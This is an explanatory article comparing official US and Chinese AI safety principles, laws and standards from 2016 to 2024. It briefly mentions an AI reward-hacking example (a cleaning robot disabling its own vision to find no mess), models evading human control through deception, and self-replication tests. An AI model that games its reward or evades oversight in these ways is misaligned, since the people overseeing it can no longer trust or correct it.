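# Principles of AI safety in official US and Chinese policy

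## What counts as a government's principle of AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a system its operators can no longer control. The United States and China lead the world in advanced AI, and both governments have published statements on how the technology should behave for about a decade. The Obama White House published a report on AI in 2016, and China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued a development plan in 2017. Senior officials in both countries already saw large benefits and new risks in AI, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*.

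Orders, standards, speeches and joint declarations since then have repeatedly used the words "safe", "secure", "trustworthy" and "controllable". This shared vocabulary occasionally reflects agreement, but a word in an act of Congress carries more authority than the same word in a conference speech, and the main Chinese terms have no single English equivalent. Even the official name of the technology now differs between the two countries. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) as the official American term, a change the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

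### Principle, rule, standard, norm

A normative principle is a general statement of how people ought to build, use or govern AI. One example is "Ensure that AI is always under human control," which an expert committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology included in a list of six ethical norms in 2021. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, classes the list as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the views of the Communist Party's leaders. The human-control norm gives developers a goal but includes no test for meeting it and no penalty for failing.

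A binding rule adds a duty and a consequence for failing to meet it. In China, for example, a company may not legally launch a model before filing it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

A technical standard gives engineers a procedure to follow. China's national standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025, requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it at least once a month. It is unclear how binding this requirement is. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the final text in *Cybersecurity Technology*, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. The China Media Project says that a model has to pass the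 regulator's standards before the company can file it. If so, the standard is in effect mandatory for any company that wants to launch a model, whatever the standard's formal status.

A diplomatic norm is something governments expect of one another. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the United States, China and 27 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Sheehan notes that Beijing signed partly because the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and partly to remain included in international discussions of AI. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman's Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), rates this as the most significant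 advance from the two countries' discussions. The promise is much more specific than anything in the Bletchley text, though neither can be enforced in court.

Wording can move between these categories. The 2021 line on human control reappeared almost unchanged in October 2023, when Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short document on how the world should govern AI. The line still carried no penalty, but it now had the top leadership's endorsement.

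### Who outranks whom

American documents rank in a fairly clear order, with statutes at the top. Only Congress can repeal a statute, normally with the president's signature, though a court can strike one down. As of early 2025, Camp and Bachman considered the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 the most significant national law on AI. The act is mainly about research and American leadership. It created advisory bodies and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to work on frameworks for AI.

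An executive order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction written for the Congressional Research Service. Another report from the Service, also titled *Executive Orders*, says that an order that contradicts a statute will generally have no legal effect. Any later president can also revoke an order. The Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. The first President Bush imposed the requirement, Clinton dropped it, the second Bush revoked Clinton's order, and Obama revoked the second Bush's.

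President Biden set national principles for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in Executive Order 14110 in 2023. President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, and in Executive Order 14179 he ordered a review of the policies made under Biden's order. The revocation did not by itself undo the work agencies had already done, and by then they had finished most of the tasks Biden had given them.

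The White House Office of Management and Budget sends federal agencies memoranda on how to buy and use AI. These bind the agencies but affect private developers only through government contracts, and a new director can replace them without asking Congress. NIST's guidance binds no one. The agency describes its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary and can rewrite it at any time. Speeches have no legal force. When Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could paralyze AI development, no company's duties changed, but the policy direction was clear to federal officials.

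China has more layers of policy documents than the United States. The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks only some of them, because several of the documents that matter most for AI are not legislation.

| Document | Standing | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Party resolution, such as the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 | Outside the legal ranking, but politically above it | The Party leadership, usually by adopting newer wording |
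| Law | Below only the constitution | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee |
| State Council plan, such as the AI plan of 2017 | Policy that ministries and provinces carry out | The State Council, with a new plan |
| Ministry measure, such as the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms | Binding, but below laws and State Council regulations | The body that issued it, or the State Council |
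| AI Safety Governance Framework of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Guidance | TC260, which has already replaced version 1.0 with 2.0 |
| Foreign ministry paper | A position for other governments to read | The ministry, with a new paper |
| Leader's speech | No legal rank, sometimes great political weight | The leader, in a later speech |

The Party is at the top because Article 3 of the law places legislation under its leadership. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers the report that the leadership delivers to each Party Congress arguably the most authoritative document in the system. Yet a phrase in a Party text does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. Under Article 91, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or organizations unless a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, gives it grounds. A regulator therefore needs such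 grounds to turn "controllable" into a duty.

Formal rank can also understate a document's importance. Much of Chinese government operates through notices, decisions and opinions, which are not formally law but which officials treat as law, according to teaching slides from the University of Würzburg. TC260's framework also ranks low in the table, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets its second version as a roadmap for standards, and so as an early indication of what companies may have to do later.

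Speeches are the hardest to classify. By Party convention, a text that a committee has approved outranks the words of any one leader. Xi's words are a partial exception, at least for predicting policy. In April 2025 he spoke on AI at a Politburo study session, one of the regular two-hour meetings where top leaders learn about a topic he chooses. The newsletter ChinaTalk recommended reading the official summary closely because so few of his own remarks on AI are published.

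After an election, a new US administration can drop a principle within a day. Chinese principles tend to fade from use as newer phrases replace them, and it can be hard to tell when one no longer counts as the government's position.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which engineers working in English treat as separate. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), who teaches cybersecurity at Wuhan University, borrows a definition of safety as preventing the system from harming its surroundings and security as preventing threats in the surroundings from harming the system. In Zhao's example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have a safeguard for every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on a software update and changes how the car perceives the road, a security failure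 that undermines the safety argument. Zhao warns that if every problem is labeled *anquan* in the review documents, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete and never ask for an analysis of attackers.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and English readers saw at once that its priorities had changed. The change would not show in Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". Zhao would like researchers to use *anbao* (安保) for "security" instead, but accepts that existing laws and standards will keep their names.

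Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure whether the difference shows up in official texts. They scored how strongly pairs of words cluster within a 15-word window in American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "safety" clustered most strongly with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* clustered most strongly with "stability" (0.24) and "testing" (0.23), and slightly less strongly with "filing" (0.20). Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments are regulating different things under one name, and that this is why coordination fails.

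The counts are too small to support such a broad conclusion. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows in the entire American collection. A 15-word window that moves one word at a time covers each word 15 times, so this looks like a single mention. "Stability" has about nine mentions in the Chinese texts.

The documents themselves are better evidence. The Chinese generative AI standard lists 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include "undermining national unity and social stability". The China Media Project takes this as a sign that political security comes first in Chinese thinking about AI safety. An earlier TC260 document, which CSET also translated, lists more than 30 risks under the same word, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and wrong answers about China's political system. It also has a clause on the hardware supply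 chain.

But *anquan* does not always mean censorship. The Third Plenum decision of 2024 puts its clause on AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosafety, and covers the Party's concerns about AI-generated content in a separate section. From this placement, Sheehan infers that the drafters had large-scale dangers to the public in mind.

Translators still have to choose an English wording, and their choice can change the claim. The Party's English version of the same plenum clause is a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". An English reader could take the official wording as a promise to monitor AI and Sheehan's as a plan to regulate it. The choice between "safety" and "security" can also change how a statement reads.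 The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua on a 2023 national security meeting in Beijing, where participants wanted to "safeguard political security" and improve the "security governance" of internet data and AI. With "safety governance" instead, the sentence would start to look like a reply to the American scientists and executives who had just warned that AI could endanger humanity. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI *anquan* uses "security" throughout, although the opening pages mention Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking, which most English-speaking readers would associate with safety.

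### Controllable by whom?

In Chinese texts, the word most often paired with *anquan* is *kekong* (可控), "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, lists three possible meanings: political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology. A fourth meaning, human control of the machine itself, has become more prominent lately.

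The supply meaning of "controllable" is old. Brookings' *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (2021) recounts Xi's argument for adopting foreign technology only where it is "controllable", which reflected worry about foreign equipment inside Chinese networks. For years senior leaders also repeated that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from context that they were thinking of national security and sovereign control, and much less of how the systems themselves behave. The machine meaning is plain in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, which adds a principle on preventing loss of control (失控) and calls for ultimate human control, as China Daily reported. Xi applied "loss of control" specifically to AI in his July 2026 speech to the conference.

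A system can be controllable in one of these senses but not another. For example, a model that nobody can switch off might run on chips made entirely in China. Readers can only judge which sense is meant from the context. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", in the English version published by the state magazine Beijing Review. He had just called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, which suggests that he was concerned about systems going wrong but doesn't rule out the other senses.

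### Five questions for any principle

Because so much depends on setting, principles are easier to compare once it is clear what each one protects and from what danger, who must act, how binding it is, and who judges a breach.

If an American official in late 2026 says that AI should be safe and controllable, the official probably wants to protect users, the public and critical infrastructure from products that fail or are misused. "Controllable" would most naturally mean that an operator can override the system or shut it down. Companies are expected to act, mostly voluntarily. In September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The safety pact that Trump unveiled with the industry was voluntary, according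 to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). So the official's remark binds nobody, no official is responsible for judging whether it has been breached, and an injured person would have to sue under some older law. In 2024 the answer to who must act would have been different, because Biden's order had given federal agencies a long list of work.

If a Chinese official made the same remark, it would cover the public too, along with social stability, the Party's hold on power and the country's technological independence. The dangers are forbidden content, cyberattacks, a cutoff of foreign chips and, increasingly, AI that escapes human direction. Which danger comes first would depend on the official. A diplomat speaking abroad would likely stress AI escaping human direction, and an internet regulator forbidden content. Companies must act under state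 supervision. Like the American remark, this one isn't law, but a Chinese developer has good reason to treat it as a condition for approval, and before the product is released, the CAC judges whether the developer has met that condition.

The second question rules out some official texts. After Biden and Xi met in November 2023, the White House published an account that said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and "improve AI safety" through government talks. Xinhua's account, which Brookings compared with it, said they had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and mentioned no danger.

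## The first national principles, 2016 to 2022

### The Obama report and China's plan

In October 2016 the Obama administration set out its view of AI in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council thought it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. It argued that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" because the government ought to do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified. Either way, it said, the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research into more distant ones. This argument holds only while work on today's failures also prepares for later ones. The council hedged a little by recommending that a subcommittee watch for milestones in AI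 and report on them to senior officials.

The council was stricter about systems closer to use. It wrote that developers should not deploy a system unless they have "justified confidence" that it is "safe and controllable". China's State Council used nearly the same phrase in its AI plan nine months later, but the US council clearly meant it in the engineering sense. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that, if rewarded for a room free of mess, might disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. The example came from the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the White House workshops that fed into the report, and now runs the AI company Anthropic.

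The government's own role was modest. Regulators were to start by asking whether existing rules for cars, aircraft and other products already covered the risk, and to look for ways to keep compliance costs down. The 161 responses to a White House request for public comment generally advised against broad regulation of AI research or practice. The government would also convene debates, monitor safety and fairness, pay for basic research and use AI in its own services.

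China's State Council gave the state a much bigger role in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. The plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets dated targets through 2030, by which time China aims to lead the world in AI and have a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Companies would choose technologies and products, while the state would plan, help with funding, write ethical rules and move research between civilian and military use.

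The Chinese plan warns of risks to jobs and privacy, strain on existing law and trouble in international relations, as well as far-reaching effects on economic security and social stability. It calls for AI's development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It also expects AI to help protect social stability by detecting shifts in group psychology early enough for officials to respond. The American report has no equivalent proposal, although it does discuss the use of AI by police and courts.

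To manage the risks, the State Council called for supervision of algorithms from design to use, and for tougher action against data abuse. It wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and an initial body of AI law and the ability to assess and control AI's security by 2025. According to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, the Chinese government first expressed an intention to tackle the ethics of AI in this plan.

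### Four American lists

Washington produced four lists of principles between 2019 and 2022, each for a different reader, and the meaning of "safety" shifted with the reader.

President Trump's February 2019 order to federal agencies, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has five principles that focus more on the country than on the technology: make breakthroughs, develop technical standards, train workers, earn public trust while protecting civil liberties, and open foreign markets while keeping critical technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The order doesn't name China. The word "safe" occurs once in the five principles, in a phrase about reducing barriers to testing and deployment. Later in the order, the president asks for standards that would make AI less vulnerable to attack. An agency official could reasonably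 have concluded from the order that the main dangers were foreign adversaries and unnecessary regulation.

The order also gave the Office of Management and Budget 180 days to advise agencies on regulating AI, but the office took nearly 21 months (FedScoop, 2020). Its *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), which officials usually call M-21-06, is addressed to regulators and covers AI outside the federal government, mostly in the private sector. The office told regulators to avoid any "precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard, and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary.

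Safety is the ninth of the memorandum's ten principles. Agencies should promote systems that are safe, secure and "operate as intended", and most of the detail that follows is about cybersecurity. The fourth principle, on risk, probably matters more. Under it, regulators need not reduce every foreseeable risk, and they should compare an AI system with what would happen without it. The rules should presumably allow a driving system that crashes less often than human drivers do. The office considered a harm unacceptable if its expected costs were greater than its expected benefits.

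In an appendix to M-21-06, the office wrote that when people delegate decisions to AI, the AI's pursuit of its goals may diverge from what they originally intended, a concern familiar to AI safety researchers. The office thought that existing approaches to risk remained relevant because people who delegate to other people already face some of the same problems, but it acknowledged that AI might place new demands on those approaches. It also limited the memorandum to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specialized tasks.

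Sixteen days later Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). It covered the government's civilian use of AI and excluded defense and intelligence agencies, which already had their own principles. Its nine principles require agencies to use AI that is lawful, worth the risk, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable, monitored, transparent and accountable. Safety includes resilience against manipulation. Agencies should also keep mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use, a principle of human control that applies only to one agency's application at a time.

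The order had more practical force than most principles because it required agencies to list their uses of AI, find those that broke the principles, and plan either to fix or to retire them. It gave the public no right to sue. Any president could revoke the list, but Congress later gave it a small place in statute. A provision reproduced by CustomsMobile required the budget office to consider the nine principles when writing its guidance on government AI.

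In October 2022, the Biden administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which sets out five protections for people on whom AI is used: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The first begins, "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems," according to the text in Digital Policy Alert's *US* (2022). Safety therefore covers both a machine that injures someone and a benefits system that doesn't work. Under the blueprint, developers should test systems before deployment, keep monitoring them afterwards, and be prepared not to deploy them at all.

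Akin Gump's *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes this focus on harms as a change from earlier guidance. The Blueprint covers public and private systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. But it is a white paper and, according to its disclaimer, "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Friedler (2026) nonetheless traces its influence on the budget office's AI memorandum of March 2024, which the office replaced in April 2025, after Trump returned to the presidency.

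### Three Chinese texts

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance in 2019, according to *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*. That June the committee issued eight Governance Principles for everyone involved in developing AI. The committee probably also had foreign readers in mind, since China Daily published an English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the same day.

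The fifth principle covers safety. DigiChina's translators call it "Secure/safe and controllable" because *anquan* has both meanings. The committee asked for systems that are more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and that resist tampering. It said developers should "gradually" make them auditable and traceable, but set no deadline. In the eighth principle, the committee called for research into future risks from "increasingly advanced AI". On this point the Chinese experts looked further ahead than the American budget office, which considered only narrow AI a year later.

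In September 2021 the same committee published the Ethical Norms that contain the line on keeping AI always under human control. The six basic norms and 18 specific ones apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, including the officials who regulate it. The norm on control is mainly about individuals, who may refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time, or stop the system. Suppliers should prepare for emergencies and give users an easy way to leave AI mode. Nobody may use AI to endanger national security.

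Translation again affects how strong the principle sounds. In CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), AI is "always under human control". The version in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI policies, has "meaningful human control", although the Chinese sentence contains no word for "meaningful". That term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and the Obama administration's report had called it undefined. AGORA also labels the norms as proposed, although their last article puts them into effect on publication.

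The third text, a position paper on the ethical governance of AI, was meant for other governments. The foreign ministry published it in November 2022, and Chinese diplomats submitted it to the UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva, where they had presented a paper on military AI the year before. The ministry urged governments to put ethics first, define who is responsible for what, and keep AI under human control. It also said researchers should avoid immature technology that could have serious consequences. The ministry opposed exclusive blocs and attempts to obstruct other countries' technological development. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China about six weeks earlier, so foreign diplomats almost certainly understood this as criticism of US policy. From then on, Chinese statements on AI safety abroad often also asserted a right to equal access to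 the technology.

### M-21-06 and the 2019 principles, item by item

M-21-06 and the Governance Principles are the most comparable pair, since both deal mainly with AI outside government and appeared within 18 months of each other.

| M-21-06 | Chinese principles of 2019 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public trust | Part of 5, "trustworthiness" | Weak. Trust helps adoption in one text and is a quality of the system in the other |
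| 2. Public participation | Part of 7, open collaboration | Weak. Only the American text gives the public a say on draft rules |
| 3. Scientific integrity and information quality | None | No counterpart |
| 4. Risk assessment and management | 8. Agile governance | Partial. Only the American text openly accepts some risks |
| 5. Benefits and costs | None | No counterpart |
| 6. Flexibility | 8. Agile governance | Good. Both want governance to keep up with the technology |
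| 7. Fairness and non-discrimination | 2. Fairness and justice | Mostly wording |
| 8. Disclosure and transparency | Parts of 5 and 6 | Mostly wording |
| 9. Safety and security | 5. Secure/safe and controllable | Good, apart from "controllable" |
| 10. Interagency coordination | Part of 7 | Weak |
| None | 1. Harmony and friendliness | No counterpart |
| Remarks on competition, outside the ten | 3. Inclusivity and sharing | Weak. The American text has nothing on green development or regional gaps |
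| Part of 1 | 4. Respect privacy | Partial. Privacy has no item of its own in the American list |
| Part of 5, on liability | 6. Shared responsibility | Weak |
| A passage on regulatory cooperation, outside the ten | 7. Open collaboration | Partial. The American text also aims to help American companies |

Only two rows match well, and even in those, the budget office was telling regulators how to decide whether to act, while the Chinese committee was telling developers and users how to behave.

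If a hiring tool discriminates against some applicants, but less than the recruiters it replaces, a regulator following M-21-06 should count the improvement in the tool's favor and might decide not to regulate it. The Chinese fairness principle makes no such comparison. It asks developers to eliminate bias in data, design and use, and it also promotes equality of opportunity, a broader social aim than avoiding unlawful discrimination. The Chinese standard is stricter as written, but the principles gave no one a duty to check whether developers had met it.

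The two texts differ on transparency mainly in who gets to see inside the system. The American memorandum considers disclosure that helps ordinary users understand an application and experts understand a decision, and only where existing law leaves a gap. The Chinese text also recognizes people's right to know, but its fifth principle groups transparency with "supervisability" and auditability, which are more useful to an inspector than to a customer.

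The Chinese list does not include cost-benefit analysis. The committee wanted both to encourage innovation and to remove risks, but gave no method for choosing when the two conflict. The American memorandum, M-21-06, uses cost-benefit analysis to choose. Under its risk principle, that analysis can override other considerations, so a regulator may knowingly leave a danger in place because the benefits are larger. The Chinese committee put "human-machine harmony" first, together with human values, human rights and the security of society. M-21-06 has no similar principle, and an American agency would struggle to test a draft rule against harmony.

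### From the OECD to the G20

The two governments accepted one common list in June 2019, the same month as the Chinese principles. The list began at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States but not China. On May 22, 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted a recommendation with five principles for AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centered values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The recommendation also includes five pieces of advice for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change.

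Japan chaired the G20, which includes China, that year. Less than three weeks after the OECD vote, G20 ministers met in Tsukuba and attached the OECD's principles to their joint statement. They supported the five principles but only "took note" of the advice to governments, which would have affected their own policies most directly. Trump, Xi and the other leaders welcomed the text in Osaka at the end of June and described it as non-binding.

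China thus accepted a sentence asking those who build and run AI to respect human rights, the rule of law and "democratic values". This required little of China, because the text doesn't define democratic values and the Chinese government describes its own system as a democracy. The safety principle is just as vague. AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but the text gives no threshold or test for what is unreasonable and names no body to decide. Human control appears only as an example of the safeguards that developers should adopt where they suit the context.

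In May 2024, OECD members added to their own version that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The 2019 G20 text has no such provision. The G20 agreement still had some value because either government could later quote the other's acceptance of the five headings, but it gave them no common way to tell whether a particular system was safe.

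### UNESCO

China also endorsed a longer and more demanding text, this time without the United States. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation distinguishes safety risks (unwanted harm) from security risks (vulnerability to attack). It states that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and that no one should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

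The last point is hard to reconcile with the State Council's 2017 plan, which called for using AI to monitor the public mood and keep society stable. China's support for the Recommendation is weak evidence that its policy had changed, because UNESCO recommendations are not treaties and require little more from members than periodic reports on what they have done.

The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, during Trump's first term, so it had no vote on the Recommendation. It rejoined under Biden in July 2023 but did not separately accept the Recommendation, because governments do not sign or ratify such texts. In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the country would leave again. The withdrawal takes effect on December 31, 2026, so the United States is still a member as of early December. China remains a member and has not withdrawn its support for the Recommendation.

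## National texts on general-purpose AI, 2023 and 2024

Before 2023, most official texts on AI dealt with systems built for one task. The American memorandum on regulation, M-21-06, covered only "narrow" AI, and China's first two AI regulations, as Sheehan describes them, covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, could be used for many tasks. One user might ask it to tidy up a contract and the next might ask how to grow a dangerous microbe, and OpenAI couldn't know in advance what each user would ask. Officials who were used to judging AI by its use needed another basis for judging it.

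American officials focused on what a model could do, whether or not anyone intended to use it that way. Chinese regulators began with what chatbots said, applying the kind of control they already had over online content, and addressed models' dangerous capabilities about a year later.

### NIST's framework and the company pledges

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, too soon after ChatGPT's release to cover it in much detail. According to the framework, a trustworthy system has seven characteristics: it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair.

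NIST took its definition of "safe" from an international standard, under which a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment. Those conditions are much harder to define for a chatbot, which people use for almost anything, than for a car's brakes. NIST also recommended that people be able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behavior. It left each organization to decide how much risk to accept, so two companies could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

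In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight pledges from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies pledged to test models with the help of outside experts, share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy), and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also pledged to label AI-generated images and sound, publish each model's limitations, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

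The testing pledge shows the new idea of risk most clearly. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to test whether their models could hack, control physical systems, "self-replicate" (make copies of themselves), or help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They also agreed to test for bias and discrimination.

Pledges about particular models, however, applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not cover most chatbots already in use. The document also leaves unclear whether this threshold would rise as better models came out. If it did, a company slightly behind the leaders could sign every pledge without the model-specific ones applying to its next release. The White House called the pledges "only a first step" toward binding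 obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on October 30, 2023. The text, published in the Federal Register, sets out eight guiding principles. AI must be safe and secure. The government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy and civil liberties, manage its own use of AI well, and lead internationally. As part of the last principle, the government would promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", a group that almost certainly included China.

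The principles guided federal agencies, while section 4.2 of Biden's order imposed a reporting duty on companies. That duty depended on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model", which is a large model, trained on broad data and useful for many purposes, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards for users, because the definition covers what the model can do without them.

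Nobody can tell how dangerous a model will be before training it, so Biden used computing power as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department defined better criteria, it was to require reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

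Computing power is useful as a threshold because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training a model. But it is a crude measure of danger, since a small model can be better at something harmful than a huge one. The lower biological threshold suggests that the drafters knew this.

A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but it did not have to achieve any particular result. While NIST was still writing guidance on such tests, the developer had to include the results of any it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events, and self-replication.

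### Why the reporting duty was easy to revoke

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry to assess whether it can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first used this power on AI developers on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced AI models. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports.

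The bureau justified the reporting requirements almost entirely on defense grounds in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau said that makers of aircraft, missiles and cybersecurity software would want to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many models there were, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. The government also needed to prepare the defense industry for foreign adversaries or terrorists who might use such models to develop weapons. It therefore collected test results on self-replication as part of a survey of the defense industry.

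This use of the act was ingenious but narrow. The provision the bureau cited covers reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony. It allowed Commerce to find out that a model was dangerous, but not to stop the company from releasing it.

The reporting duty was weak because the act permits a president to collect this information "in his discretion" but doesn't require it, so Biden's successor could choose to stop. The quarterly rule might have lasted a little longer if finalized, because an agency normally needs a new public procedure to withdraw a finished regulation. But it was still a proposal when AGORA collected its copy, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in mid-November, after the election. Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack.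 The power to collect information remained in the act, so a later president could revive the duty with another order.

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023 to continue work begun under Biden's order. Sheehan describes its core mission as improving the testing of frontier models for safety risks. The institute was also created without an act of Congress.

### The Interim Measures

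In July 2023, seven Chinese agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Public Security, issued rules for generative AI that took effect on August 15. Their legal basis is four existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Article 4 first requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of virtues, and prohibits them from generating material that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It then addresses discrimination, intellectual property, the rights of other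 people, and accuracy.

Article 9 may be the most demanding, since it makes a provider responsible as the *producer* of what its model generates, even though developers can't fully predict a model's answers. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the provider has to stop the output, remove it, correct the model (by retraining it, for example) and report the matter to the authorities.

Before launch, Article 17 requires a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment, and its provider to file its algorithm with the regulator. A general chatbot almost certainly qualifies, because it will discuss politics with any user unless its developer prevents it. Officials can then inspect the service and require explanations of its training data and algorithms. If no other law sets a penalty, they can issue warnings, order corrections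 and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The measures do not cover AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape control. They contain a fair amount of encouragement for the industry, including support for domestically made chips and "tolerant and cautious" management.

### How extreme risks reached the Party's texts

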